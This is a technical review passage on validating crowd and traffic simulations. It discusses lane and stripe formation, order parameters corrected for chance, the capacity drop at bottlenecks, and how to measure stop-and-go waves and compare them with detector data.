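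The comparison may favour the network, since Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a broader comparison would need careful calibration of the other models. The corridor test also appears to use only the 18 runs in which the exit was as wide as the corridor, and to leave out the ten with narrowed exits, which produced the highest densities. It therefore covers a new width but not a new density. Liang and colleagues leave open how the network would perform in layouts it has never seen. The Eindhoven station simulator by Minartz and colleagues, also a neural network, matches the diagram up to about one person per square metre.

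A simulated crowd can slow down as density rises and still not move like a real one. In the campus scene that Appelle and Lynch used to test video generators, real people slowed down only slightly as density rose, while the generated people slowed down more clearly. A tester who expected the textbook drop in speed would have judged the generated videos more realistic than the recording.

### Models with the diagram built in

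If every simulated agent uses Weidmann's formula to set its walking speed from the density around it, the crowd will reproduce Weidmann's diagram, and would do so even if real people behaved quite differently. The agreement shows that the program applies the formula correctly, but it is no evidence that the model is realistic.

The formula can also enter a model less visibly, as a force. *The repulsive force in continous space models of pedestrian movement* (2008) starts from a measured single-file relation, $v=0.94\,\Delta x-0.34$, where $v$ is walking speed and $\Delta x$ is the distance to the person in front. In steady walking, the repulsive force has to cancel the urge to speed up, so the paper calculates the force that does this at each measured speed. The resulting force looks like a psychological assumption, but it restates the measured relation between speed and distance.

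The Intelligent Driver Model has a milder version of the problem. If all cars drive at the same constant speed, its equation reduces to

$$s=\frac{s_0+vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}}}$$

so the parameters fix the gap at every speed, and with it the diagram for steady traffic. With the typical values from Treiber and colleagues, the gap at 36 km/h is 18 m. For cars 5 m long, this gives 43 cars per kilometre and a flow of about 1,560 per hour. Someone who has adjusted the time headway $T$ to match the measured flow in dense traffic learns nothing new when the simulation returns that flow.

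The diagram can influence language-model agents through their prompts. The simulation in *Model Capacity Frontier* uses Weidmann's formula to calculate how hard it is to cross each part of the floor. It then uses the results to describe in the prompts how crowded an area is, so agents can choose to avoid the crowd. If such a simulation produced a plausible relation between density and speed, a tester would first have to find out how much of it came from the formula.

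Reproducing the measured curve is a weaker test of a very flexible model, even when nobody has built the curve into it. Kretz derived a flow formula from the social force model for identical people walking in a regular pattern, and fitted it to five very different published diagrams. The fits required repulsion strengths from 3 to 35 m/s² and ranges from 0.17 to 2.5 m. Kretz takes this as a sign that the conflicting data may all be valid and that this version of the model is realistic. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second is weaker because a formula that can fit all five diagrams would also have fitted incorrect ones.

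A model with a built-in fundamental diagram can still be tested. *Phase coexistence in congested states of pedestrian dynamics* (Seyfried, Portz and Schadschneider, 2010) takes its agents' step length and safety distance from published measurements, including the relation $d=0.36+1.06\,v$. With identical agents, the simulation matched the average speed at each density, as expected. But even with 70 people on the track, the simulated agents kept moving slowly and evenly, while the soldiers in the experiment repeatedly stopped.

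The average hides this difference because, at about 2.2 people per metre, the soldiers' speeds clustered around zero and 0.15 m/s, and few of them walked at the mean speed. When the researchers varied the spacing and reaction parameters from agent to agent, long stops appeared in the simulation too. Nobody had programmed the stops, so they are better evidence of realism than the matching curve, although the researchers had chosen how much the agents should vary. However, the moving soldiers kept to about 0.15 m/s as density rose, while the moving agents' speed changed.

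## Lanes and other patterns in pedestrian crowds

A simulated crowd can slow down by the right amount as it gets denser and still form the wrong lanes, or none at all. In *Ordering in bidirectional pedestrian flows and its influence on the fundamental diagram* (2011), Zhang, Klingsch and colleagues had two groups of people walk towards each other in a corridor. In some runs the groups settled into steady lanes, while in others the lanes kept shifting. Below two people per square metre, the relation between density and speed was the same in both cases.

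### How lanes form

Suppose a corridor holds one person per square metre, half of them walking each way at 1.2 m/s, and bodies are 0.5 m wide. Oncoming people approach at 2.4 m/s, and a walker will collide with any whose centres are less than 0.5 m to either side of their own, a strip 1.0 m wide. In a well-mixed crowd, each walker faces 0.5 × 2.4 × 1.0 = 1.2 potential collisions per second, and each one makes somebody step aside. A walker who happens to step in behind a person going the same way meets fewer oncoming people and has less reason to move again. People therefore sidestep more often where the directions are mixed than where they are sorted, so the sorted strips grow into lanes.

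*Lane nucleation in complex active flows* (Bacik, Bacik and Rogers, 2023) turned this idea into a theory for low-density crowds. Walkers in the theory go straight until they meet, somewhat like molecules in a thin gas, and then sidestep by a random amount. They drift away from places with many oncoming people, which builds lanes, while the randomness of the sidesteps blurs them. The theory predicts that a mixed crowd always begins to form lanes if everyone walks in one of two exactly opposite directions.

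The theory needs no rule about following others or keeping to one side. *Evacuation Dynamics* (2008), a review, also notes that lanes can form without a preferred side. Zhang and colleagues, however, attribute lanes to people closely following someone going their way. Rogers told Physics World that researchers still had no consensus on the physical origin of lanes.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are known as the Jülich corridor runs, after the German research centre that provides the data. In May 2009, up to 350 people took part in 22 runs in a corridor 3.0 or 3.6 m wide. The researchers controlled the density by changing the width of the entrances. When people could choose which side to leave on, stable lanes formed at once and each stream took its share of the width. In the other runs, people with odd numbers had to leave on the left and those with even numbers on the right. Lanes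 still formed, but they varied in time and place. They showed up clearly in maps of walking velocity but not in maps of density, so an engineer using only a density map could miss them.

Feliciani and Nishinari (2016) studied how lanes develop in a corridor 3 m wide and 10 m long. They distinguished five phases, according to *Large-scale pedestrian flow experiments under high-density conditions* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2017). Lanes were most stable when the two streams were equally large, but this was also when people had to move sideways the most to form them.

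In *Mutual anticipation can contribute to self-organization in human crowds* (2021), Murakami and colleagues visually distracted some of the walkers in a crowd. Lanes took longer to form, and even the undistracted walkers had trouble avoiding collisions. In *Robust spatial self-organization in crowds of asynchronous pedestrians* (2024), Tomaru, Nishiyama and colleagues had two groups of 24 people walk past each other 20 times with a metronome and 20 times without one. When people stepped in time with the metronome, they wandered less from side to side, formed more and narrower lanes, and came closer to colliding with oncoming walkers.

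Studies disagree about whether lanes let more people through. *Evacuation Dynamics* reports two-way flows of 1.8 to 2.8 people per metre per second, compared with about 1.4 for one-way flow. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of flow with the same participants on the same day and found the opposite, with a maximum of about 1.5 for two-way flow and 2.0 for one-way flow. They point out that some earlier comparisons ignored density. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, whether two-way flow was higher depended on density.

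### Stripes where streams cross

Streams that cross at an angle form stripes. If one stream heads east and another heads north, both at 1.2 m/s, the northbound people move north-west relative to the eastbound stream. They get through most easily along north-west lines that are free of eastbound people, so both streams break up into diagonal rows. In general, the stripes run parallel to the difference between the two velocities. When streams meet head-on, this difference points along the corridor, so the stripes are ordinary lanes.

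Unlike lanes, the stripes move. In this example they advance north-east at about 0.85 m/s, while each person keeps walking east or north. Science News compares such stripes to those on a barber's pole.

Zanlungo, Feliciani and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and modelling of macroscopic and microscopic dynamics of a pedestrian cross-flow*, recorded 56 men in two 3 m wide streams that crossed at right angles. The starting density ranged from 0.25 to 2.5 people per square metre in six steps. They repeated each setting at least six times, in shuffled order so that participants could not easily learn a strategy. They used the angles between nearest neighbours to examine the stripes that formed.

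*Analyzing stripes in crossing pedestrian flows using temporal matrices* (Nyczka and Mullick, 2025) uses 116 trials from Rennes, France, in which two groups of about 18 people crossed at one of seven angles from 0° to 180°. For every pair of people from different groups, Nyczka and Mullick found where the two paths came closest and who got there first. People in the same stripe tend to pass ahead of the same members of the other group, so a table of who went first shows how many stripes there were and who belonged to each. They also treated each group as an ellipse and derived how the number of stripes and the crossing time depend on the angle. A modeller could compare both quantities with those in a simulation.

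### A score for lanes

For a straight corridor, researchers often use an order parameter, a number that is near 1 when the crowd is sorted into lanes. They divide the corridor lengthwise into $K$ narrow rows and count the people walking left, $L_k$, and right, $R_k$, in each row $k$:

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(L_k-R_k)^2}{(L_k+R_k)^2}$$

A row scores 1 if everyone in it goes the same way and 0 if equal numbers go each way. But a row with only one person also scores 1, whatever the rest of the crowd does.

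To see how large this effect is, suppose that each of the $n$ people in a row is equally likely to walk either way, independently of the others. Write $x_i=+1$ if person $i$ walks left and $-1$ if they walk right. The expected score of the row is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\right)^2\right]=\frac{1}{n^2}\left(\sum_i\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]+\sum_{i\ne j}\mathbb{E}[x_ix_j]\right)=\frac{1}{n}$$

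because every $x_i^2$ is 1 and the products of different people's directions average to zero. With two people in a row, random mixing gives an average score of 0.5, and with ten it gives 0.1. Narrow or short rows hold few people, so they score high by chance.

Nowak and Schadschneider (2012), in *Quantitative analysis of pedestrian counterflow in a cellular automaton model*, adapted the score from physics and corrected it for chance. If $\Phi_0$ is the average score of a randomly mixed crowd, their corrected score is

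$$\tilde\Phi=\frac{\Phi-\Phi_0}{1-\Phi_0}$$

The measure is 0 on average for random mixing and 1 for perfect lanes. It is negative when the rows are more evenly mixed than expected by chance.

In a later experiment, Bacik, Sobota and colleagues (2025), *Order–disorder transition in multidirectional crowds*, corrected the score for chance. They kept everyone's recorded position, shuffled the walking directions among them, and subtracted the shuffled crowd's score from the original. This also corrects for unequal streams. If 80% of people walk one way, even long, well-mixed rows score about 0.36 without the correction. The correction mattered here because the crowd was thin, rarely above 0.4 people per square metre. At that density, a strip 0.6 m wide and 8 m long holds about two people, so the uncorrected score would have been well above zero even without lanes.

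### High scores in a learned model

*Simulation of collision avoidance behavior in crowd movement by data-driven approach* (Liang and Lee, May 2026) used the uncorrected score to test a neural network trained on the Jülich runs. One part of the network generates each walker's next velocity, and another learns to distinguish generated velocities from recorded ones. Liang and Lee trained the network on five runs in the 3.0 m corridor and tested it on four in the 3.6 m corridor, which they divided into 12 rows of 0.3 m.

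The recorded and simulated crowds both scored between 0.88 and 0.96, and Liang and Lee conclude that the model reproduces lanes effectively. But they analysed a stretch of corridor only 6 m long, so each row covers 1.8 m². The table shows the score that random mixing would produce in such rows, and the result of applying Nowak and Schadschneider's correction to a raw score of 0.90. The calculation assumes people are scattered at random and leaves out empty rows.

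| Density (people per m²) | Average people per row | Score by chance | Corrected value of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.37 | 0.84 |

The chance level depends heavily on the length of the rows. In Nowak and Schadschneider's 40 m long simulated corridor, it was only about 0.07 at about one person per square metre.

The recorded crowds probably did form lanes, since Zhang and colleagues saw them. The simulated scores are close to the recorded ones, and both have a similar chance level if the densities match. But chance narrows the range in which the scores of a good model and a bad one can differ. The recorded scores fell from 0.96 to 0.88 as the entrances widened and more people came in, and chance alone would also lower the scores as the rows fill up. In three of the four tests, the number of participants matches a run in which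 Zhang and colleagues described the lanes as unstable, so a score near 0.9 does not mean that the lanes were steady.

Some of the simulation's order also comes from the recordings. Each simulated person enters at the recorded time and place, and real people may have started to sort themselves before that point. It would be useful to know the score when agents simply walk straight ahead from these positions. Liang and Lee give no lane scores for the versions of their model without collision penalties. Those scores would have shown how much the lanes depend on avoidance.

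The collision results are more informative. Liang and Lee watched 30 pairs of people in the recordings avoid each other, mostly by swerving. During training, the program therefore projects a walker's path with constant forward speed and sideways acceleration, and the paths of oncoming neighbours with constant velocity. If the walker and a neighbour would come within 0.4 m of each other in the next five seconds, the network receives a penalty. It receives a second penalty when people walking in the same direction get too close.

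| | Collisions with oncoming people | Collisions with people going the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded crowd | 0.34% | 0.93% |
| Model without either penalty | 9.87% | 16.27% |
| With the penalty for oncoming people | 0.43% | 9.56% |
| With both penalties | 0.36% | 6.13% |

These rates assume each person is an ellipse 0.4 m wide and 0.24 m deep. The first penalty nearly eliminated the excess of head-on collisions. But in the full model, people going the same way still collided at over six times the recorded rate, and at over 30 times that rate in one test. The lane score cannot detect this fault, because two people going the same way can walk through each other without changing the counts in their row.

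### Why producing lanes is a weak test

Lanes form even among particles that can't see where they are going or anticipate what others will do, yet modellers often present lanes as evidence that a simulation is realistic. In a colloid, which is a liquid with tiny particles suspended in it, oppositely charged particles form lanes when an electric field drives them through each other. Nowak and Schadschneider took their score from research on such particles. Lanes also occur in plasmas, which are gases containing charged particles.

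Lanes also appear in very different mathematical models. In the 2025 theory by Bacik, Sobota and colleagues, hard spheres that slide round each other are enough to form lanes. *A Class of Non-Local Models for Pedestrian Traffic* (2011) obtains them from equations for a continuous density, with no individuals. *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds* reports lanes in the social force model above a critical density, although the simulated people don't strategize, communicate or imitate each other.

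The same is true of stripes. Zanlungo and colleagues compared several models of their crossing experiment, which differed in whether bodies were discs or ellipses and in whether agents took body shape into account when avoiding each other. The most detailed model fitted the measurements significantly better than the simplest one, while a version with elliptical bodies whose agents ignored body shape did relatively badly. All the models produced stripes, although nobody had adjusted them to do so. Because the models were closely related, this is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models, but it shows that stripes can appear in a model that gets other things wrong.

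Testing for lanes still has some use because a model that never forms them in a two-way corridor is missing something basic. Schadschneider and Seyfried recommend including lanes in a set of tests, but say that safety analysis needs quantitative predictions. They also complain that modellers choose their own criteria and tend to prefer those their model does well on.

### Onset, number and width of lanes

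The time that lanes take to form is harder to match. Jin and colleagues measured it at densities up to nine people per square metre, in a ring-shaped corridor 1.5 m wide. Everyone first walked in the same direction, then about half turned round on command. The table shows some of the 14 runs.

| Density (people per m²) | Time until lanes formed | First pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 s | Two lanes |
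| 2.2 | 7 s | Two lanes |
| 4.0 | 11 s | Two lanes |
| 5.7 | 16 s | Three lanes |
| 7.7 | 48 s | Three lanes |
| 7.7 | 77 s | Two lanes |
| 9.0 | 32 s | Three lanes |

A simulator that takes a minute to form lanes at two people per square metre would fail this comparison, even if its final lanes looked right. The two runs at 7.7 also show how much runs can differ, so a modeller should compare many simulated runs with the range of measured times.

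The number and width of lanes depend on the setting. In the ring, each lane was about 0.5 to 0.75 m wide. In the steady Jülich runs, each stream could take up half of a 3.6 m corridor. The 2025 experiment by Bacik, Sobota and colleagues had a typical spacing of 1.2 m, or 0.6 m per lane, which is about the width of one person's shoulders. No single lane width is correct for every simulation, but a simulation of a particular experiment should reproduce the width measured there. A mismatch can reveal errors in how far ahead or to the side agents react. In the continuous-density model, for example, the number of lanes falls as the interaction range grows.

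People also form lanes inside narrow passages. According to Schadschneider and Seyfried, the capacity of a passage grows almost in proportion to width above 0.6 m. As the passage widens, the lanes move apart gradually, and people in neighbouring lanes fit together more closely, like the teeth of a zip. If the lanes were independent, capacity would jump each time the passage became wide enough for another one. In a model where people occupy 40 cm cells, a door can widen only by a whole cell, so the model cannot reproduce the gradual increase.

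### When lanes break down

Nowak and Schadschneider's results show why it is worth testing the density at which lanes fail. They used a version of the floor field model in which agents can follow a virtual trail left by others. The model formed nearly perfect lanes but gridlocked far too easily. When agents did not anticipate oncoming people, every simulation above about 3.1 people per square metre ended in a complete standstill, and some did at 1.25. Experiments at the time had reached more than 3.5 people per square metre without gridlock, and the later ring experiment produced lanes at nine.

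When the researchers made agents avoid cells that oncoming people were about to enter, gridlock almost disappeared. But the simulated corridor was a loop, so people who left at one end came back in at the other. With open ends and a steady supply of new people, the improved model still gridlocked above about 2.1 people per square metre. The ring experiment also used a loop, and its participants were told to keep moving forward as far as they could, so it does not show that a real open-ended corridor would keep flowing at such densities.

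Lanes can also fail when people head in too many directions. Bacik, Sobota and colleagues tested this in a gymnasium with 83 participants in one session and 70 in another. Each short side of an 8 by 6 m area had five gates, and each person had a card showing which gates to use. In the most orderly of the five scenarios, most people walked straight across, while in the others more crossed at an angle. Each scenario ran nine times in random order, and participants did not know the purpose of the study.

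The corrected lane score fell to zero when the walking directions within each stream had a standard deviation of about 16°, compared with the 13° that the theory had predicted. People in the disordered crowd walked about 30% more slowly than those in lanes. Bacik, Sobota and colleagues warn that widening a pedestrian crossing may therefore add less capacity than planners expect, because it lets people cross at more angles.

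Checking this threshold would reveal some faulty models but not others. In the theory, the threshold depends strongly on how long people take to dodge each other, and if they dodge very quickly, even a slight spread of directions prevents lanes. But hard and soft spheres have similar thresholds, so a model could reproduce the correct angle with a crude description of human bodies.

Real lanes are also temporary. In the ring-corridor experiment described in *Traffic Instabilities in Self-Organized Pedestrian Crowds* (Moussaïd and colleagues, 2012), up to 60 people quickly formed lanes, which then dissolved and formed again. The number of clusters of people following one another alternated between five or fewer and ten or more. In the denser ring studied by Jin and colleagues, a pattern of three lanes lasted between 15 and 116 seconds before it turned into two. In one case, a gap opened in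 the middle lane, the person leading the outer lane went through it, and the others followed.

A model whose lanes last forever could therefore be as unrealistic as one that never forms them. Nowak and Schadschneider started simulations with lanes already in place and measured how long the lanes lasted. With strong trail-following, three lanes survived for about four minutes and four lanes for about one minute. The experiments had different shapes and densities, so these times are not directly comparable, but a modeller could run the same test in a copy of the ring.

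Testers can also check whether a model responds correctly when conditions change. When Bacik, Bacik and Rogers told participants to pass others on the right, the lanes tilted, as their theory had predicted. Karol Bacik told SciTechDaily that this slowed people down (*The hidden mathematics of crowds*). A modeller could add the same rule to a simulation and compare the tilt and the loss of speed. The metronome and distraction experiments offer similar comparisons. A model adjusted to produce ordinary lanes is unlikely to pass these tests by accident.

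### Oscillations in very dense crowds

At the highest densities, crowds show patterns even without opposing streams. When everyone in the ring walked the same way at nine people per square metre, movement stopped completely after almost three minutes. The flow then jumped to about 0.6 people per metre per second, stayed high for about two minutes and gradually fell almost to zero again. Jin and colleagues think this may correspond to "crowd turbulence", a dangerous kind of motion that Helbing and two co-authors reported from the Hajj pilgrimage to Mecca.

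Gu and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) found a more regular pattern at the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain, where thousands of people pack into a small square. According to ZME Science, hundreds of people at a time spontaneously oscillated together. Most of them were not trying to walk anywhere, so neither a lane score nor a count of people passing a line would describe this motion.

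Average speed over a long period would not show the oscillation either, because people who sway back and forth end up near where they started. Testing a model of a packed square requires comparing the oscillation's period, its size and the number of people who move together with those in a real crowd. The model also has to include pushing between bodies. Jin and colleagues suggest that pushing from behind kept their crowd moving at high densities.

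### Faster is slower

In 2000, Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek simulated people who caused jams by hurrying to the door, which is known as the "faster is slower" effect. The effect was a prediction, and there were no suitable data to test it. Many modellers still came to expect a good evacuation model to reproduce it, and Jin and colleagues list it with lanes among the phenomena that crowd studies had revealed. A new model that showed the effect could then look realistic merely because it agreed with an older model.

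Later experiments supported both sides. Pastor and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental proof of faster-is-slower in systems of frictional particles flowing through constrictions*, found the effect in people leaving a room, sheep entering a barn and grains flowing through a narrow opening. In all three, trying or pushing harder could reduce the flow. Nicolas, Bouzat and Kuperman (2017), in *Pedestrian flows through a narrow doorway*, found the opposite when they asked some participants to behave selfishly and the others to be polite. The flow increased with the share of selfish people.

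The results may be compatible, because Nicolas and colleagues limited the pressure in the crowd, while the effect in the simulations depends on friction between people pressed together. Greater urgency could then speed up a crowd until the pressure at the door becomes high enough to cause blockages. That point probably depends on the width of the door and how hard people push, but it is difficult to measure because experimenters cannot safely create the pressures of a real crush.

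A developer who adjusts friction until hurrying slows the crowd may get the wrong result for a busy but safe exit, where hurrying helps. A more informative test would be to simulate both kinds of experiment with the same parameters and check whether hurrying raises the flow in one and lowers it in the other.

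## Traffic jams: onset, shape and movement

Like a crowded door, a motorway bottleneck can let fewer vehicles through once a jam has formed behind it. Road jams are easier to measure than crowd crushes because many motorways have detectors that log the number and speed of passing vehicles every minute. But the jams stretch over kilometres and last for hours, so a simulation has to cover similar distances and times before anyone can tell whether its jams are realistic.

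### How real jams behave

*Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram* (Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, 2010) lists regularities found on motorways in several countries. Jams start at bottlenecks, such as ramps, slopes, lane closures and accidents. A study of about 400 jams on the German A5 motorway found none that clearly formed without a bottleneck. Drivers who join the back of a jam may see no reason for it, because the bottleneck can be kilometres ahead. Cars on a circular road can jam without a bottleneck, but on open motorways this seems to happen rarely, if at all.

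The moment of onset is random. Kerner, Koller and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Features of Spontaneous and Induced Traffic Breakdowns in Free Flow*, grouped measurements from a three-lane stretch of the A5 by traffic flow and counted how often traffic broke down in each group. For one on-ramp, they fitted the probability

$$P(q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(6800-q)/456}}$$

where $q$ is the flow across all lanes in vehicles per hour, averaged over 15 minutes. The formula gives 15% at a flow of 6,000, 50% at 6,800 and 82% at 7,500. These figures are probably too high for an average day, because the data came only from days with a breakdown. The groups were also 940 vehicles per hour wide, and the curve does most of its rising within about two of them, so its steepness is uncertain. Still, a simulated road that always jams at exactly the same flow is missing something.

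After a jam forms at a bottleneck, fewer vehicles usually get through than before, which researchers call the capacity drop. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, cite drops of 3% to 18% at different sites, and of 5% to 18% at a single merge. *Empirical Validation of Continuum Traffic Flow Model of Capacity Drop* (2025) gives about 10% as typical, half the figure in the original paper on the Intelligent Driver Model. But according to *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (2021), Anderson and Davis averaged several hundred days of data from three Californian bottlenecks and saw no evidence of a drop. A modeller therefore needs a measurement from the bottleneck being simulated.

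The size of the capacity drop strongly affects how long a queue grows and how long it lasts. Suppose a bottleneck can pass 6,000 vehicles per hour and 6,300 arrive for one hour. Without a capacity drop, 300 vehicles are waiting at the end of the hour. With a drop of 10%, only 5,400 get through and 900 are waiting. If arrivals then fall to 5,000 per hour, the queue clears in 18 minutes without the drop and in two and a quarter hours with it.

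Han and colleagues filmed two sections of road in Nanjing with drones and traced the drop to individual drivers. After braking, some drivers took several seconds longer than usual to speed up again, which opened a gap in front of them. In one example, two drivers were late by 3.5 and 4.2 seconds. At 2,000 vehicles per hour in a lane, a car passes every 1.8 seconds, so each delay left room for about two more cars. Gaps can partly cancel if drivers hesitate at different places at nearly the same time. Han and colleagues use this to explain why standing queues discharge more vehicles than moving jams.

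Because of the capacity drop, a jam clears only when the inflow falls below the level that started it. In the example above, 5,700 vehicles per hour can pass freely on a clear road, but the same flow makes an existing queue grow. Researchers call this dependence on history hysteresis. One way to test a simulation for it is to slowly raise and then lower the inflow, and compare the flows at which the jam appears and disappears.

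Another test is to send a jam from further down the road through the bottleneck. On the A5, a jam that passed an on-ramp on 22 March 2001 left lasting congestion there, but one that passed the same ramp on 23 June 1998 did not. Kerner and colleagues infer that the flow in 1998 was too low to sustain congestion. Treiber and colleagues note that the optimal-velocity model's transition to congestion has no hysteresis, so the model fails this kind of test.

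Inside a long jam, stop-and-go waves travel upstream, against the direction of driving, at 15 to 20 km/h. The speed depends on the country and the mix of vehicles, but hardly on the kind of jam. Simple arithmetic gives a similar value. If cars stand 7 m apart and each driver moves off 1.5 seconds after the one ahead, the front of the queue moves upstream at about 17 km/h. The downstream end of a jam either stays at the bottleneck or moves upstream at this same speed. The upstream end has no typical speed, because its movement depends on how quickly vehicles arrive.

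The waves usually grow as they travel upstream. They follow one another at intervals of 4 to 60 minutes, or about 1 to 15 km, and tend to be closer together in more severe congestion.

### Space-time diagrams

A space-time diagram shows all of this. Time runs along the horizontal axis, position along the road runs up the vertical axis, and colour shows the speed of traffic at each point. A car's path is a line that climbs to the right and flattens where the car slows down. A queue behind an accident appears as a block of slow traffic with a level upper edge, and stop-and-go waves appear as stripes that slope downwards.

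If researchers have the paths of all vehicles, they can divide the diagram into small cells and calculate the speed in each as

$$V=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i t_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance that vehicle $i$ travels inside the cell and $t_i$ is the time it spends there. *Virtual trajectories for I-24 MOTION* (2023) does this for a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. On the morning of 22 November 2022, stop-and-go traffic began at around 6:20 and lasted until 9:00.

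Detectors give a coarser picture. On most German motorways they are 1 to 3 km apart, which is about the distance between waves, so it can be unclear which wave at one detector matches which wave at the next. Treiber and colleagues use a smoothing method to fill in the diagram. They put virtual detectors on the simulated road and process the real and simulated data in the same way, so that any distortion affects both.

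Comparing two diagrams by subtracting them cell by cell can penalize a good simulation. Suppose the recorded speed at every point in a jam alternates between 20 and 60 km/h, changing every five minutes. Simulation A produces the same waves five minutes late. It has 60 km/h wherever the recording has 20, and the reverse, so it is wrong by 40 km/h in every cell. Simulation B has no waves, just a steady 40 km/h, but it gets a better score because it is wrong by only 20 km/h in every cell.

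Nobody could have predicted those five minutes, because the onset of a jam depends on chance. Delaying simulation A by another five minutes would remove its error except at the beginning and end of the jam. It makes more sense to compare properties of the waves that don't depend on when the jam started, and to judge the timing separately over many days and simulated runs.

### Measuring speed, spacing and growth

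Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *Calibration and validation of models describing the spatiotemporal evolution of congested traffic*, propose three such properties and a way to calculate each from ordinary detector data. For the wave speed, they compare the speed records $V_i(t)$ and $V_j(t)$ of detectors at positions $x_i$ and $x_j$. A wave with velocity $c$ needs the time $(x_j-x_i)/c$ to get from one to the other, so they look for the velocity at which the shifted records agree best:

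$$c=\arg\max_{c'}\sum_{i}\sum_{j>i}\mathrm{Corr}\!\left[V_i(t),\,V_j\!\left(t+\frac{x_j-x_i}{c'}\right)\right]$$

A negative wave velocity $c$ means that the waves travel upstream. The period $\tau$ is the time by which a single detector's record must be shifted for its peaks to line up with the original record again, and the distance between waves is $|c|\,\tau$. The size $A_i$ of the waves at each detector is the standard deviation of speed there. Fitting a straight line to $\ln A_i$ against position and multiplying its slope by $c$ gives the growth rate per unit of time.

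Treiber and Kesting applied this to about 30 jams on the A5 from April and May 2001. Waves in long jams moved at 16 to 17 km/h and were always more than 1 km apart, while isolated waves moved at about 18 km/h. To be included, a jam had to cover at least three detectors and contain at least three waves, which excluded nearly half of the otherwise suitable jams.

Treiber and Kesting then simulated one of the jams with two models, the Intelligent Driver Model and the Human Driver Model. The second adds a reaction time and lets drivers respond to several cars ahead. They adjusted the inflow from a ramp until the average speed next to the bottleneck was right, so they could not then improve the waves by changing the bottleneck.

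| | Recorded jam | Intelligent Driver Model | Human Driver Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave speed (upstream) | 17 km/h | agrees | agrees |
| Time between waves | 10 min | 6 min | 8 min |
| Growth rate (per hour) | 5 | about 10 | about 5 |

Wave speed is a weak test because both models pass it. Any model with sensible gaps and reaction times will probably come close, as the arithmetic with 7 m and 1.5 seconds suggests. The growth rate of the waves distinguishes the models much better. Waves become 2.7 times as large in 12 minutes at a rate of 5 per hour, and 7.4 times as large at 10 per hour. Changing the parameters of the Intelligent Driver Model did not help much. Treiber and Kesting suspect that reaction times and looking further ahead are both essential, but one jam is too little evidence to be sure.

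They also explain why they don't use more familiar measures, such as the gap drivers keep and total travel time. The gap varies so much from person to person, and from minute to minute, that good and bad models fit it about equally well. Total travel time averages out the waves.

The three properties leave out how far the jam reached and how long it lasted. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that could measure both. The program marks every point of the diagram where traffic is slower than a chosen speed and joins neighbouring points into connected regions. Researchers can then compare the length, duration and area of these regions, and the number of times waves split or merge, with those in a simulation.

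### Kerner's objection to standard models

Researchers disagree about which facts a model must reproduce. The physicist Boris Kerner divides traffic into three phases. Free flow has no congestion. In "synchronized flow", the downstream end of the congestion stays at a bottleneck. A "wide moving jam" travels upstream through other bottlenecks. In *Failure of classical traffic flow theories* (2016), Kerner argues that the standard theories have failed because they cannot show how traffic breaks down. In his account, free flow can persist at a busy bottleneck for a long time, until a large enough disturbance changes it to synchronized flow.

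Kerner and colleagues looked for these disturbances in German detector data from 1996 to 2014. They found slow groups of vehicles, with an unusually large share of lorries, moving along the motorway at 85 to 88 km/h. Most breakdowns began when one of these groups reached the area near a ramp, where traffic is always a little slower. On 15 April 1996, several groups passed an on-ramp between 6:00 and 6:38 without effect, but traffic broke down at 6:39 as another went through.

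This is good evidence that congestion needs both a bottleneck and a trigger to start, but it doesn't count against all standard models. Treiber and colleagues include both conditions in their list of regularities, and they describe a platoon behind an overtaking lorry as harmless until the platoon nears a ramp. Kerner's criticism does apply to the simplest fluid model, which has no state of free traffic that a disturbance can make congested.

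The two sides disagree more about what happens next. Kerner maintains that standard models do not produce some congestion patterns. One is the "pinch effect", in which small waves form in fairly uniform congestion near the bottleneck and grow into wide jams further upstream. Another is a uniform, slowly widening jam behind a weak bottleneck.

Treiber and colleagues produced both patterns with the Intelligent Driver Model, mainly by raising the maximum acceleration $a$ from 0.73 to 1.2 m/s² and shortening the time headway to one second. With these values, free traffic at full capacity stays free after small disturbances but breaks down after large ones. If the other parameters stay the same, the model produces no widening jam when $a$ is below 0.93 m/s² and no waves at all when $a$ is above 1.3 m/s².

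Treiber and colleagues also ran a model that Kerner had helped to design. It uses 19 rules to update a vehicle's speed and allows a range of gaps at each speed instead of a single one. That range was supposed to be the model's most important feature, but removing it left the patterns essentially the same. The model also produced some structures they had never seen in their data, such as ones that travel upstream at over 40 km/h, but the timing of its waves was often closer to reality than in the Intelligent Driver Model.

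Both kinds of model can produce these patterns, so the patterns cannot settle the dispute. The wide scatter in plots of flow against density, which Kerner treats as typical of synchronized flow, cannot settle it either. When Treiber and Kesting simulated identical drivers with a single preferred gap at each speed, virtual detectors still recorded widely scattered points.

Measurements of how disturbances grow from car to car are more informative. In the 25-car experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the growth levelled off along the line instead of steepening as the standard models predict. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) found the same pattern in a second experiment, in which drivers had to follow closely. *Empirical analysis and simulation of the concave growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2015) also contrasts the standard prediction with the growth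 observed in NGSIM, a set of vehicle paths from American motorways. *Common feature of concave growth pattern of oscillations* (2016) reports that drivers in the 25-car line sometimes kept a smaller gap at a higher speed.

These results support Kerner's doubts about a single preferred gap, but three phases aren't needed to explain them, since a standard model with added randomness can produce the same growth. Treiber and Kesting see no evidence in the A5 data against the standard kind of instability, though detectors a kilometre or more apart record little of what happens to the first few cars behind a disturbance.

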